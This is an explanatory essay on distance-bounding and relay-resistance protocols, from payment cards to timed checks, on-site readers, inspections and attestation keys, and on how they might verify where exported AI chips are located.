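The usual deterrent to terrorist fraud also becomes less effective. Some protocols make a prover who gives an accomplice everything needed to pass the check also give away the long-term key. This deters provers who value the key. Desmedt and colleagues imagined Alice renting her electronic passport to a traveller, Brigitte. Alice can then commit a crime at home and have an alibi, because border officials have recorded her abroad. But Brigitte can also commit crimes as Alice, and Desmedt and colleagues compare the arrangement to Russian roulette.

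A smuggler wants a false alibi for a chip, with records that place it in Malaysia while it works in China. But the smuggler may control both ends of the scheme and so have no accomplice to fear. The owner also has much less reason to guard the chip's identity key than a cardholder has to guard a bank card, because the key protects the verifier, not the owner's money.

Distance hijacking is also a plausible worry, because a data centre may hold thousands of chips that answer honestly. Cremers and colleagues propose tying each timed reply to one prover, here a chip, so that a verifier cannot mistake one chip's reply for another's.

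Home confinement is the use of short-range radio that most closely matches export control. The authorities distrust the person wearing the ankle bracelet, and the monitor that checks for the bracelet is in that person's home. Avoine and colleagues use home confinement to illustrate both distance fraud and terrorist fraud, in which an accomplice stays near the monitor while the offender is away. But only the authorities may remove the bracelet, and they can inspect it for damage when they do. The buyer of an AI chip owns it and can keep it for years in a building that no official may ever enter.

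## Distance bounding: timing the reply

Distance bounding detects a relay by the delay it adds. The verifier sends a challenge, measures how long the correct reply takes, and calculates the farthest away the prover could be. Avoine and colleagues define distance bounding as authentication combined with an upper limit on distance. Distance bounding needs both because a quick reply from an unidentified device shows only that something is nearby.

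### Why the reply time gives only an upper limit

The calculation is

d ≤ c (t_round trip − t_processing) / 2

where d is the distance to the prover, c is the speed of light (about 30 cm per nanosecond), t_round trip is the time the verifier measures, and t_processing is the time the prover needs to produce its reply. Suppose a reader gets the right answer after 100 nanoseconds and knows that the card needs 40 of them to respond. The signals were travelling for at most 60 nanoseconds, in which light covers 18 m, so the card is at most 9 m away.

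The card may be much closer than the round-trip time suggests, because a slow cable, a busy card or an owner who deliberately delays the reply will lengthen the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a dishonest owner can't make a distant device look near, provided that the device can't give the right reply before the challenge arrives and can't work faster than the verifier assumes.

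The second condition is hard to meet. In *Keep your enemies close*, Drimer and Murdoch (2007) consider a payment card that takes about 100 milliseconds to encrypt its answer. The card gets its clock signal from outside, so an attacker can speed up the clock. A 1% increase saves about a millisecond, enough for light to travel 150 km and back. The verifier could avoid this risk by subtracting nothing for processing, but the 100 milliseconds would then allow a distance of 15,000 km. The solution is to make the timed part of the card's work so short that it barely affects the distance estimate.

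Some other ways of measuring distance are easier to fool. Hancke and Kuhn reject signal strength because an attacker can transmit with more power. They also reject ultrasound. Sound travels about a million times slower than light, so cheap equipment can time it accurately, but an attacker can send the message by radio for most of the way so that it arrives early.

### Asking for one bit at a time

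Stefan Brands and David Chaum published the first concrete distance-bounding protocol in 1993. As Hancke and Kuhn describe it, the verifier and the prover each choose a string of n random bits. The verifier sends its bits one by one, and the prover answers each immediately with the next bit of its own string, so it has nothing to calculate during the timed exchange. The prover signs both strings afterwards, when the slow computation no longer affects the timing. The signature confirms that the real prover took part and which bits it received.

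A relay might try to save time by questioning the real prover before the verifier has sent its challenge. It would have to guess the challenge, and one wrong bit would make the signature fail to match. The chance of guessing all n bits correctly is 1 in 2ⁿ.

In this version, a dishonest prover could send its bits early, since they do not depend on the challenges. Brands and Chaum's second version prevents this. The prover first commits to a secret string, for example by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of it. It then forms each reply by combining the next secret bit with the challenge bit, so it can't know the right reply until the challenge arrives.

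Hancke and Kuhn wanted a protocol that a cheap card with no battery and no accurate clock could run over a noisy radio link. In their design, the card and the reader share a secret key, K:

1. The reader sends the card a nonce, a random value that it will never use again for this purpose.
2. Both devices put K and the nonce through the same function, which yields 2n bits that look random to anyone without the key.
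3. Both split the result into two registers of n bits each, R0 and R1.
4. After an agreed pause, the reader sends a random challenge bit and starts timing. If the challenge is 0, the card replies with the next bit of R0. If it is 1, the card replies with the next bit of R1. Either way, it permanently discards the bit it did not send.
5. They repeat the fourth step until they have used up the registers.
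6. The reader compares the replies with its own copy of the registers and checks that each one arrived within the time limit.

Hancke and Kuhn give an example with eight rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader's challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Card's reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

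The card may take several milliseconds to compute the function, but it finishes before the timing starts. In each timed round, the card only looks up one of two stored bits. A simple circuit can do this without waiting for a clock tick, so speeding up the card's clock doesn't produce an earlier reply. The protocol also needs no closing signature, because only a device with K could have filled the registers correctly. The same replies therefore identify the card and limit its distance.

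### The odds of guessing

An attacker beside the distant card can still question it early with guessed challenges. Half the guesses will be right, and the attacker will then have the correct reply in advance. When a guess is wrong, the card discards the bit that the attacker needs. The attacker has to guess the reply instead, and will be right half the time. The chance of surviving one round is therefore

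1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

and the chance of surviving a whole run is (3/4)ⁿ. With 32 rounds this is about 1 in 10,000, and with 64 rounds about 1 in 100 million. Brands and Chaum's protocol reaches the second figure in 27 rounds, but extra rounds cost little when each is so short.

A card that cheats without help also gets about 3/4 of the rounds right. It stores both registers, and in about half the rounds they hold the same bit, so it can send that bit before the challenge arrives. In the other rounds it has to guess, and it is right half the time.

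These odds are for a single run. Someone who could make 10,000 attempts at a 32-round check would have about a 63% chance of passing at least once, so the verifier should use more rounds or treat repeated failures as suspicious. The protocol must also prevent an attacker from running the card twice with the same nonce, because sending all 0s the first time and all 1s the second would reveal both registers. Hancke and Kuhn solve this by having the card contribute its own nonce, which makes the registers different in every run.

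Radio noise makes it necessary to tolerate some errors. If the verifier accepts any run with at least k correct replies out of n, the attacker's chance becomes

P = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) (3/4)ⁱ (1/4)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i rounds out of n. Suppose that noise corrupts 1% of replies. A verifier that insists on 64 correct replies will reject an honest card 47% of the time. If it allows two errors, it will reject the card only about 3% of the time, but the attacker's chance rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 400,000. More rounds can restore the lost security.

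None of this helps if the card gives both registers to an accomplice beside the reader, which is a form of terrorist fraud. Hancke and Kuhn explicitly assume that this does not happen.

### How precise the timing has to be

An error in the measured time produces an error in the distance of half the length that light travels in that time:

| Error in time | Equivalent to | Error in distance |
|---|---|---|
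| 1 nanosecond | One cycle of a 1 GHz clock | 15 cm |
| 74 nanoseconds | One cycle of the reader's 13.56 MHz field | 11 m |
| 9.4 microseconds | One bit at 106 kbit/s, the basic ISO/IEC 14443 rate | 1.4 km |
| 1 millisecond | About 106 such bits | 150 km |

To reproduce the 10 cm range of a proximity card, a reader would have to time replies to within about 0.7 nanoseconds. Timing between an ordinary card and reader is far less precise, because each bit at the basic rate lasts for 128 cycles of the field. Hancke and Kuhn estimate from the link's bandwidth that it can resolve distances only to about a kilometre.

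Long bits also let an attacker hide a delay. An honest receiver waits until well into a bit before deciding whether it is a 0 or a 1. An attacker with better equipment can recognise the bit near its start, and can send the reply late in the time allowed for it. If this gains half a bit's duration in each direction, the card can be 1.4 km farther away than it seems.

Timing on standard cards can therefore only limit how far away a relayed card can be, not replace the short range of the radio link. A limit of a kilometre or two would be enough to tell most countries apart, but not to show which building an AI chip is in. For finer measurements, Hancke and Kuhn proposed sending the one-bit challenges and replies as ultra-wideband pulses, which are very short and spread over a broad range of frequencies. The ordinary 13.56 MHz field would still power the card and keep the two devices synchronised.

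### A smartcard prototype in 2007

Drimer and Murdoch built what they believed was the first complete implementation of a distance-bounding protocol. They worked on Chip & PIN, the British system for payment cards that customers insert into a terminal. They had already relayed a live payment with the consent of the shop and the cardholder. In a separate test, their relay still worked with a three-second delay added.

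They adapted Hancke and Kuhn's protocol to the card's electrical contacts. The terminal's side ran at 200 MHz, or one tick every 5 nanoseconds, while the card's side ran at about 1.56 MHz, within the normal range for smartcards. Each register held 64 bits. The card needed only two registers and a little control logic added to the usual smartcard hardware, so most of the cost fell on the terminal, which needed a good high-speed clock.

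The prototype worked over connections of 0.3, 1 and 2 m. In a test over 30 cm, the terminal got the wrong bit when it read the line after 15 nanoseconds and the right one after 20, one clock tick later. Drimer and Murdoch calculated that, in the worst case, an attacker who exploits all the slack in the timing and relays signals at the speed of light would still have to be within about 6 m. That is roughly 60 times the nominal range of a contactless card, but it still confines the card to the same room or the next one.

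Both sides of the prototype were on one programmable chip, joined by lengths of wire, so the test did not include a separate mass-produced card or a noisy radio link. The 6 m figure also holds only if nobody can tamper with the inside of the terminal. Drimer and Murdoch point out that a customer who disputes a payment can't rely on a record of a successful check, because the terminal that reported the timing might have been altered.

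### Relay protection in contactless payments

Contactless payment cards follow EMV, a standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. Since 2016, Mastercard's specifications have included a Relay Resistance Protocol, which times a pair of complete messages instead of a series of single bits. The reader sends a random 32-bit number, and the card immediately returns another, which it can prepare in advance. The card also sends the minimum and maximum time its processing should take, and how long transmission should take. The reader tries again if the reply is too late, and refuses the payment after three late replies. The card later signs its number and its timing figures, so a relay can't substitute figures that allow more time.

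This broadly resembles Brands and Chaum's first version, except that it uses one long round. An attacker has only about a 1 in 4 billion chance of guessing a 32-bit number, so timing is the weak point.

In *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments* (2020), Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues built the first public implementation of a reader for the protocol and tried it with test cards. The timed exchange took 24.4 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1 milliseconds. They concluded that the protocol would stop relays that add more than 10 milliseconds but not those that add 1 millisecond or less.

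The variation explains why. Suppose the times follow a bell curve and the reader sets its limit halfway between the average times for honest and relayed payments. Against a relay that adds 10 milliseconds, the reader would reject about 1% of honest payments and accept about 1% of relayed ones. Against a relay that adds 1 millisecond, both error rates would be about 40%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

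Relays made from ordinary phones add 36 to 100 milliseconds, so the protocol should catch them. Specialist equipment for relaying car-key signals adds only a few microseconds. With equipment that fast, a relay could span well over 100 km and still add only about a millisecond.

Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022), in *Practical EMV relay protection*, found more variation when they moved the card around as a customer might. They tested a card from a different supplier at five angles and six distances between 5 and 31 mm, taking 20 measurements in each position. The first timed exchange took 53 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 13 milliseconds. The time depended mostly on the card's distance from the reader, because the card responded more slowly in some positions. The signal's travel time contributed almost nothing, since light crosses 31 mm in about a tenth of a nanosecond.

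If a reader's time limit is loose enough to accept a badly placed card, it will also accept some relayed ones. In three of ten attempts, Radu and colleagues relayed the exchange in no more time than the card's slowest recorded exchange without a relay. Mastercard replied that newer cards would be faster and therefore much harder to relay. That is plausible, but speed alone is not enough if the response time still varies. As of 2022, Radu and colleagues had found no bank-issued card that used the protocol.

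They also examined a proposal from Visa that relied on a random card identifier and timed nothing. They defeated it with a modified phone.

### Timing closer to the radio link

Radu and colleagues proposed moving the timed exchange from the payment software to the ISO/IEC 14443 layer, which handles basic communication between card and reader. Their paper, *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, explains that messages at this level need less processing, so they take less time and their timing varies less. The card later signs the random numbers and its timing figures, which ties the measurement to the payment.

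In 30 trials with two radio test devices, the new exchange took 1,116 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 microseconds, or about 350 m by the distance formula. The trials did not use real bank cards, but the same team found similarly small variation across all angles and distances when they measured a simple low-level reply from a real test card. A relay that works directly on the radio signal might still succeed. Sending and receiving the long bits takes about 1,037 of the 1,116 microseconds, and Radu and colleagues did not claim to stop specialist hardware.

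In March 2023, ISO/IEC began a project to amend the card standard, ISO/IEC 14443, initially under a title about the "time binding" of exchanges between card and reader. According to *ISO/IEC Standardisation work*, also by the researchers, the amendment adopts their protection in part, as a set of eight commands. Because these commands sit below the payment software, they could also protect door passes and other proximity cards. ISO/IEC has registered the final draft, dated 27 May 2026, for formal approval. The companion amendment on testing was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 7 May.

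Phones can do much better than cards because many already contain ultra-wideband radios. In *PURE*, Coppola, Camurati and colleagues (2024) added ultra-wideband ranging to Mastercard's payment protocol, much as Hancke and Kuhn had suggested for cards. They estimated that a relay working directly on the radio signal, with almost no added delay, could span around 100 km undetected with Mastercard's protocol, kilometres with the low-level version and about 50 cm with their own.

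They based the last figure on 300 recordings of signals between an iPhone and ultra-wideband hardware attached to payment readers. A limit of 46 cm would reject 2% of honest payments in normal positions, and relaxing it to 95 cm would cut this to 0.5%. The ranging runs alongside the rest of the payment, so the system adds only 41 milliseconds to the roughly 630 that a payment takes. It needs an active radio at both ends, so it would not work with an ordinary passive card.

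### When the reader has a reason to cheat

These measurements help the bank only if the reader reports them accurately. Chothia, Boureanu and Chen point out in *Making Contactless EMV Robust Against Rogue Readers Colluding With Relay Attackers* (2019) that the shop receives the money from a relayed payment, so its owner has little reason to enforce the check. Criminals have also infected payment terminals with malware. Mastercard's protocol gives the bank no proof that the reader checked the time.

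Their solution puts a trusted platform module (TPM) in the reader. This is a tamper-resistant security chip that keeps its own time and can sign a piece of data together with the time at which it received it. The exchange works as follows:

1. The reader gives the TPM a random number, and the TPM signs it with the current time.
2. The reader sends that signature, or part of it, to the card as the challenge.
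3. The card replies with its own random number.
4. The reader gives the card's number to the TPM, which signs it with the new time.
5. Someone other than the reader checks the signatures and compares the difference between the two times with the card's limit.

The reader can't send the challenge before the first timestamp, because the challenge is made from the TPM's signature. It can't get the second timestamp before the card's reply arrives, because it doesn't have the card's number. A dishonest reader can therefore lengthen the measured interval by delaying, but it can't shorten it.

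Chothia and colleagues describe three versions, which differ in who performs the final check. If the card does it, banks can keep their existing systems but must issue new cards. If the bank does it, cards that support Mastercard's protocol don't need to change, but the reader has to be online. In the cheapest version, an auditor does it and only the readers change. They store the signed times for the auditor, who can discover a relay afterwards but can't stop the payment.

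Boureanu and colleagues built the version in which the bank checks the timing. They then programmed a reader to ignore the time limit and relayed a payment through it. The bank's simulated system accepted the payment under Mastercard's protocol but rejected it when the reader had to supply the TPM's timestamps.

The extra step makes the timing less precise. The average exchange rose from 24.4 to 40.8 milliseconds, and the standard deviation doubled to 4.3 milliseconds. Boureanu and colleagues say this version also stops relays that add 10 milliseconds or more, but by the bell-curve calculation above it would misjudge about 12% of cases at 10 milliseconds. The errors would fall to 1% at a relay delay of about 20 milliseconds, so this version can still detect the phone relays. The TPM also counts time in milliseconds, so even with a perfectly regular card its timestamps would leave an uncertainty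 of about 150 km.

Coppola and colleagues do not design against dishonest terminals. They argue that a merchant with a registered terminal could commit fraud without a relay, and that investigators could trace the money. This is reasonable for shops, where cardholders report strange payments, but an official checking AI chips may never learn that a reader's measurements were false. The case for trusted hardware in the reader is therefore stronger for chips than for payments.

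But Chothia and colleagues assume that nobody physically attacks the TPM. That is a safer assumption about a shopkeeper than about a state with years of access to the device. Even an intact TPM certifies only the time between the reader and the card, so the signed times would stay the same if an owner moved the reader and the chip to another country together.

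## Placing a short-range reader beside the chip

The card model can therefore work for AI chips only if someone the verifier trusts knows where the reader is. In the most literal version, a data centre would have readers within a few centimetres of its chips, or of tags attached to them, and an official abroad would send challenges through those readers.

IAPS considered this idea in 2024 and rejected it. It called RFID and near-field communication (NFC), the related technology that phones use for contactless payment, "not good fits" for AI chips. Both work only at fairly close range, which IAPS puts at 1 cm to 100 m. Both also need extra components, which someone would have to install next to the chip in the data centre beforehand.

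Because a reader's range is short, its position indicates where the chip is. The main drawback is the number of readers required. A common type of AI server holds eight chips, so even if one reader could serve a whole server, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 12,500 readers, each in a known position and protected from tampering.

IAPS allows that short-range equipment might be useful if there were already an agreement to use it universally and if the added components had more secure attestation. The Chip Security Act could provide part of such an agreement, since it would accept hardware as a verification mechanism, but it covers only chips under American export controls, and the readers would still lack secure attestation.

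Later surveys do not contradict that conclusion. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms and rates timed checks as harder to fool than GPS or RFID. Avellar and Grunewald describe six ways to verify where exported chips are, and none uses a short-range reader.

### Who keeps the reader, and where

If the data-centre company keeps the reader, the official must again trust the company. The official's side could instead leave its own equipment in the data centre, as weapons inspectors have done at other people's sites for decades. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material with cameras in containers designed to reveal tampering. United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at test stands for missile engines.

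Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras in data centres, each with a cryptographic credential so that an auditor can tell which camera produced the footage. Each camera would also be in view of another, which would record any attempt to tamper with it. But cameras of the quality the IAEA uses are not commercially available.

A reader would need similar protection, and a tamper-evident box alone would not be enough, because someone could move the box to another country without breaking the seal. Officials would know the reader's position when they installed it, but would then depend on cameras, return visits or a separate location check. GPS is too easy to fake for that check. Timed messages from distant servers could locate the reader roughly, but the same servers could exchange timed messages with the chip directly.

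Cameras trained on the racks would provide much of the same assurance as the reader. They can show that nobody has carried a server out, but not that the server is genuine. A chip with an identity key can prove it is genuine over its ordinary network connection. The reader would then add only evidence that the chip producing the signature is the one in the rack. That evidence is valuable against a relay attack, but it is a modest benefit for the effort of guarding thousands of readers.

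### Radio inside a metal rack

IAPS says GPS would struggle in data centres because of radio interference and bare metal. A reader a few centimetres from the chip doesn't rely on faint signals from space, but metal is a problem for it too. The reader's changing magnetic field drives electric currents in nearby metal, and those currents produce an opposing field. A tag that works well on a plastic card may therefore get too little power when it lies against a metal case.

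An AI chip usually sits under a large heat sink inside a metal server case. A proximity reader in the aisle would be too far away and outside the metal case, so it would have to go inside the server, where the owner's technicians do maintenance. A tag on the outside of the case would be easier to read, but it would identify the case rather than the chips in it.

### A label can leave the thing it labels

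A tag with a secret key can prove only that the tag is present. *A Packageless Anti Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub THz Wave Scattering* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that even with a tag nobody can copy, authentication fails if someone moves the tag from the genuine item to a fake. The paper's design tries to prevent this by using the way very high-frequency radio waves scatter where the tag meets the item.

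The Super Micro case involved this kind of transfer, with paper labels. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The company allegedly posed as the end user while a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. To satisfy the manufacturer's compliance team, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers where the real ones were supposed to be.

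Some of the dummies were set up in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say that Ting-Wei Sun and a broker later prepared the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they then attached to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment dates his work on the dummies to December 2025 and accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared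 in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

Radio tags would have been much harder to copy than the stickers. But someone could still have moved a tag, unless removing it destroyed it or the tag was part of the chip.

### SHIELD's tag inside the package

The US military's research agency, DARPA, paid for a tag of that kind. Its SHIELD programme, now complete, aimed to keep counterfeit components out of military electronics. Counterfeits are often used chips that criminals salvaged from discarded equipment and sold as new. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes the tag as a "dielet", a chip 100 micrometres square that manufacturers could put inside another chip's packaging.

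*Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD)*, by Kane, Braun and colleagues, describes the version that the research institute SRI International built. The dielet is passive, like a contactless card. Most RFID chips need an external antenna, but the dielet has two of its own. At the factory, each dielet receives a 64-bit identity number and a secret 256-bit key, and a remote server keeps a copy of both. To check a component, the server sends a challenge through the reader, and the dielet encrypts a reply with its key. The transaction takes one or two seconds, including the time on the internet.

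The researchers demonstrated the dielet in the package of a programmable chip made by Xilinx. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) shows the dielet being placed in a small well in the package. DARPA's programme manager told AFCEA, a defence-electronics association, that a dielet costs less than a cent, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices.

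DARPA wanted SHIELD's dielet to break if anyone tried to take it out of the chip's package. The dielet would also carry unpowered sensors to register attempts to remove the package's lid, unsolder the chip or image it. This ties the tag to the component much more firmly than glue does. Bernstein and colleagues also describe attaching a dielet to the surface of a finished chip with epoxy. That would be more realistic for AI chips already in use, but it makes the dielet more like a glued-on label.

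Because the reader supplies the power, a dielet could identify an AI chip that is switched off or broken, which might help inspectors check chips in a warehouse. Reading one in a working data centre would be much harder. An antenna a tenth of a millimetre across picks up very little power, and another experimental radio chip of about that size worked only within about 1 mm. With a range that short, someone would probably have to shut the AI chip down and remove its heat sink to read the dielet. A DARPA poster lists misalignment and vertical separation among the causes of lost power, and describes work on a longer range that would not require precise placement.

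SHIELD was also designed to let a buyer test a part without knowing its history, not to show where the part was. Bernstein and colleagues considered it unworkable to track who had held a part, and gave the example of a Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before installation. The reader was therefore a portable device controlled by an Android phone or tablet. This is convenient for a buyer, but a distant official can't use the result to determine where the part is. A transaction also takes one or two seconds, which is too long to rule out a relay.

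### A trusted device attached to the computer

A second precedent uses a cable instead of a radio link. In *ProximiTEE* (2020), Dhar, Puddu and colleagues tried to protect the attestation of Intel's SGX, which runs sensitive software in a protected part of a processor called an enclave. Before sending secrets to an enclave, a user can ask it to attest to what it is. Malicious software on the computer can relay that request to a different machine, which the attacker has physical access to and can probe at leisure. The user then receives a genuine attestation from the wrong processor.

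Dhar and colleagues attach a small trusted device to the intended computer. The device detects relays by timing the enclave's replies to its challenges. It repeats the check at intervals, so unplugging it revokes the enclave's approval. In their experiments, timing distinguished nearby enclaves from relayed ones reliably enough for practical use.

This is close to what an official would want from a reader beside an AI chip. It avoids the trouble with metal, and the device tests the processor that does the computing instead of a tag glued to it. But ProximiTEE is designed for a user whose computer has been infected by a remote attacker. In that setting, the person who attaches the device wants it to stay on the right machine. A smuggler would willingly attach it to the wrong machine or move both abroad.

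*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a design that deals with part of this problem. It seals a secure processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, which might destroy the chip if someone tried to break in. Nobody could separate the two without leaving evidence. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and that producing the devices and fitting them to existing chips would take another year. Inspectors would need temporary access to each chip, and rival governments would need to be confident that neither had built in a secret weakness. The enclosure would move with the chip, so the secure processor would still need a way to establish its position, such as timed messages to distant servers.

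### Sending an inspector to the chip

An inspector who visits a data centre knows where the building is, so no one has to guard a reader between visits. Avellar and Grunewald propose a procedure in which the company first submits its export licence, a map of the racks, an inventory with serial numbers, shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, take photographs tagged with the time and position, and report any discrepancies. Visits may be scheduled or unannounced.

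The sample can be fairly small. If a fraction f of the chips is missing from a large data centre, the chance that a random sample of n will include at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

An inspector who checks 59 randomly chosen chips has a 95% chance of noticing if 5% are missing, but would need to check 299 if only 1% are missing. If nearly every server had been replaced with a dummy, an inspector who could recognise a dummy would find one within the first few checks.

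Serial numbers alone won't ensure that. After the Super Micro indictment, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to compare people's credentials with the names submitted in advance, check labels for tampering, and test whether equipment works. They also suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then requesting a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip.

A working decoy might still forward the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere. An inspector in the room can prevent this more easily than a distant official, because the inspector can cut the server off from the outside during the test. Bengio and colleagues proposed a similar measure for identity cards, using a sealed box. Isolating 59 chips for one afternoon is much more practical than isolating a whole data centre all year.

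The main weakness is labour. Avellar and Grunewald consider inspections effective but costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. They think the $450 million the government has requested for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year would not fully close the agency's resource gap. Accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but the accreditation system does not exist yet. Current rules also do not generally require companies to keep the inventory logs that inspectors would need.

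Ansari judges that inspections could be deployed now but notes that they cannot provide continuous monitoring. If chips might move between visits, Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras and perimeter controls, and perhaps gather the chips into fewer data centres. They think the technology is ready and that the hard part is getting political consent to that much access. Inspectors can also learn only a limited amount from the sites a country declares. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

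### Sending the chip to an embassy

The verifier can also stay in one place and have the chip sent in. Avellar and Grunewald describe random return requests, in which BIS would keep a registry of chips and their owners, draw serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Owners might have 24 to 48 hours to ship them. Staff would check each chip's identifiers and send it back. Late or missing chips, or signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation.

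This preserves the best feature of the office door: the verifier owns the place where the check happens and knows for certain where it is, and the chip itself has to be brought there. Relaying messages to an embassy from a chip somewhere else is therefore not enough.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the tight deadline helps to confirm that the chip was already in the country. The deadline alone is a loose limit on distance, since an airliner flying at 900 km/h covers 21,600 km in 24 hours and Shenzhen is only about 2,600 km from Singapore. But a smuggler would still have to take a particular chip out of service, get it across a border unnoticed and hand it over in time. This might be feasible once, but doing it for every random request would be expensive and would create new chances of being caught. Avellar and Grunewald would also require a well-known carrier such as FedEx or DHL, to reduce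 the risk that the owner ships the chip from an unauthorised place.

The burden on honest owners looks small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would already swap about nine a year. BIS could lend a replacement while an owner's chip is away.

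The government would have to do much more of the work. The registry doesn't exist, and extending it to chips that other countries re-export would require those countries' help. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Asking the chip to sign a challenge would be a stronger test, but the embassy would also need a compatible server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

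## Which chip answered, and whether it is the one computing

A short-range reader and a longer-range timed exchange both locate whichever device answers. The verifier recognises that device by its identity key, so the result applies to the AI chip only if the key cannot leave the chip. If an owner could copy the key into a second device, the verifier might locate that device instead and learn nothing about the chip.

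IAPS divides timed location checks into the same two parts, finding a position and proving an identity. It analyses the first at length, but for the second it assumes the chip can keep its key secret and leaves the open questions to later research.

### How Nvidia's chips prove their identity

Nvidia built identity keys into its AI chips to protect customers' data. A hospital that rents a chip from a cloud company, for example, may not want the company's staff to see its patient records. Nvidia's "confidential computing" encrypts the data on its way to the chip and stops the machine's operator from reading it there. Before sending anything, the hospital needs evidence that the chip is genuine.

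Much of the design is proprietary. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, published code and experiments on an H100. They describe the following process:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a unique identity key, burned permanently into tiny fuses. Only a security processor inside the chip appears to have access to it.
2. Nvidia signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to one of its chips. Further certificates connect this one to Nvidia's root certificate, which the verifier has to trust from the start.
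3. Whenever the chip starts up, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware (its internal software) to produce a second key, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the chain of five certificates, using its own copy of the root, and asks an Nvidia server whether any of them has been revoked.
5. The chip signs a report with its attestation key. The report has 64 records of firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with the values Nvidia has approved.

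A genuine chip with altered firmware should fail the last step. Nvidia can revoke a copied key, but it first has to discover the copying.

### What changed between Hopper and Blackwell

The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 belongs to its successor, Blackwell. According to Nvidia, Hopper introduced the attested start-up process, so older chips such as the A100 can't be identified this way.

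For a single chip, Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure for both generations. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes.) The differences that Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe mostly concern data moving between chips:

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Attesting a single GPU | Standard procedure | Same procedure |
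| Data between the GPU and the server's main processor | Encrypted, then copied through shared memory | Same, or encrypted directly on the link if the other hardware supports it |
| Data between the GPUs in an eight-GPU server | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Gu and colleagues also found signs in Nvidia's code that Blackwell's security processor can take on more of the start-up work. These changes protect customers' data better, but they are not evidence that the identity key is harder to extract. For confidential computing, both generations need a compatible Intel or AMD main processor, which not every server has.

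### If the key leaves the chip

Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip could extract its key. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that confidential computing does not cover. Excluding them is reasonable for a hospital renting from a well-known cloud company, but a smuggler may have unsupervised access to the chip for years.

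Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to damage the chip permanently. A smuggler needs the chip to keep working in one country while its key is used to answer location checks in another, so an attack that ruins the chip defeats the purpose. Because every chip has its own key, the smuggler would also have to repeat the attack for each one. These difficulties may be enough to deter a company that fears discovery. For adversaries with more resources, possibly including states, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls for robust protection against tampering.

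The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for ping-based checks, argues that these checks would reuse the attestation already in the chips and introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. They would still inherit any existing vulnerabilities and give owners a new reason to exploit them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, objects that the draft Chip Security Act does not specify how to verify location if someone compromises the protected part of the processor.

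### Recognising a chip by its physical quirks

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without a stored key, using the small differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Their software measures these differences by making a GPU's many similar processing units race one another. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on each unit reads a shared counter and adds one to it, so the number a thread reads shows its place in the order. The order differs from chip to chip, so the results of many rounds form a fingerprint.

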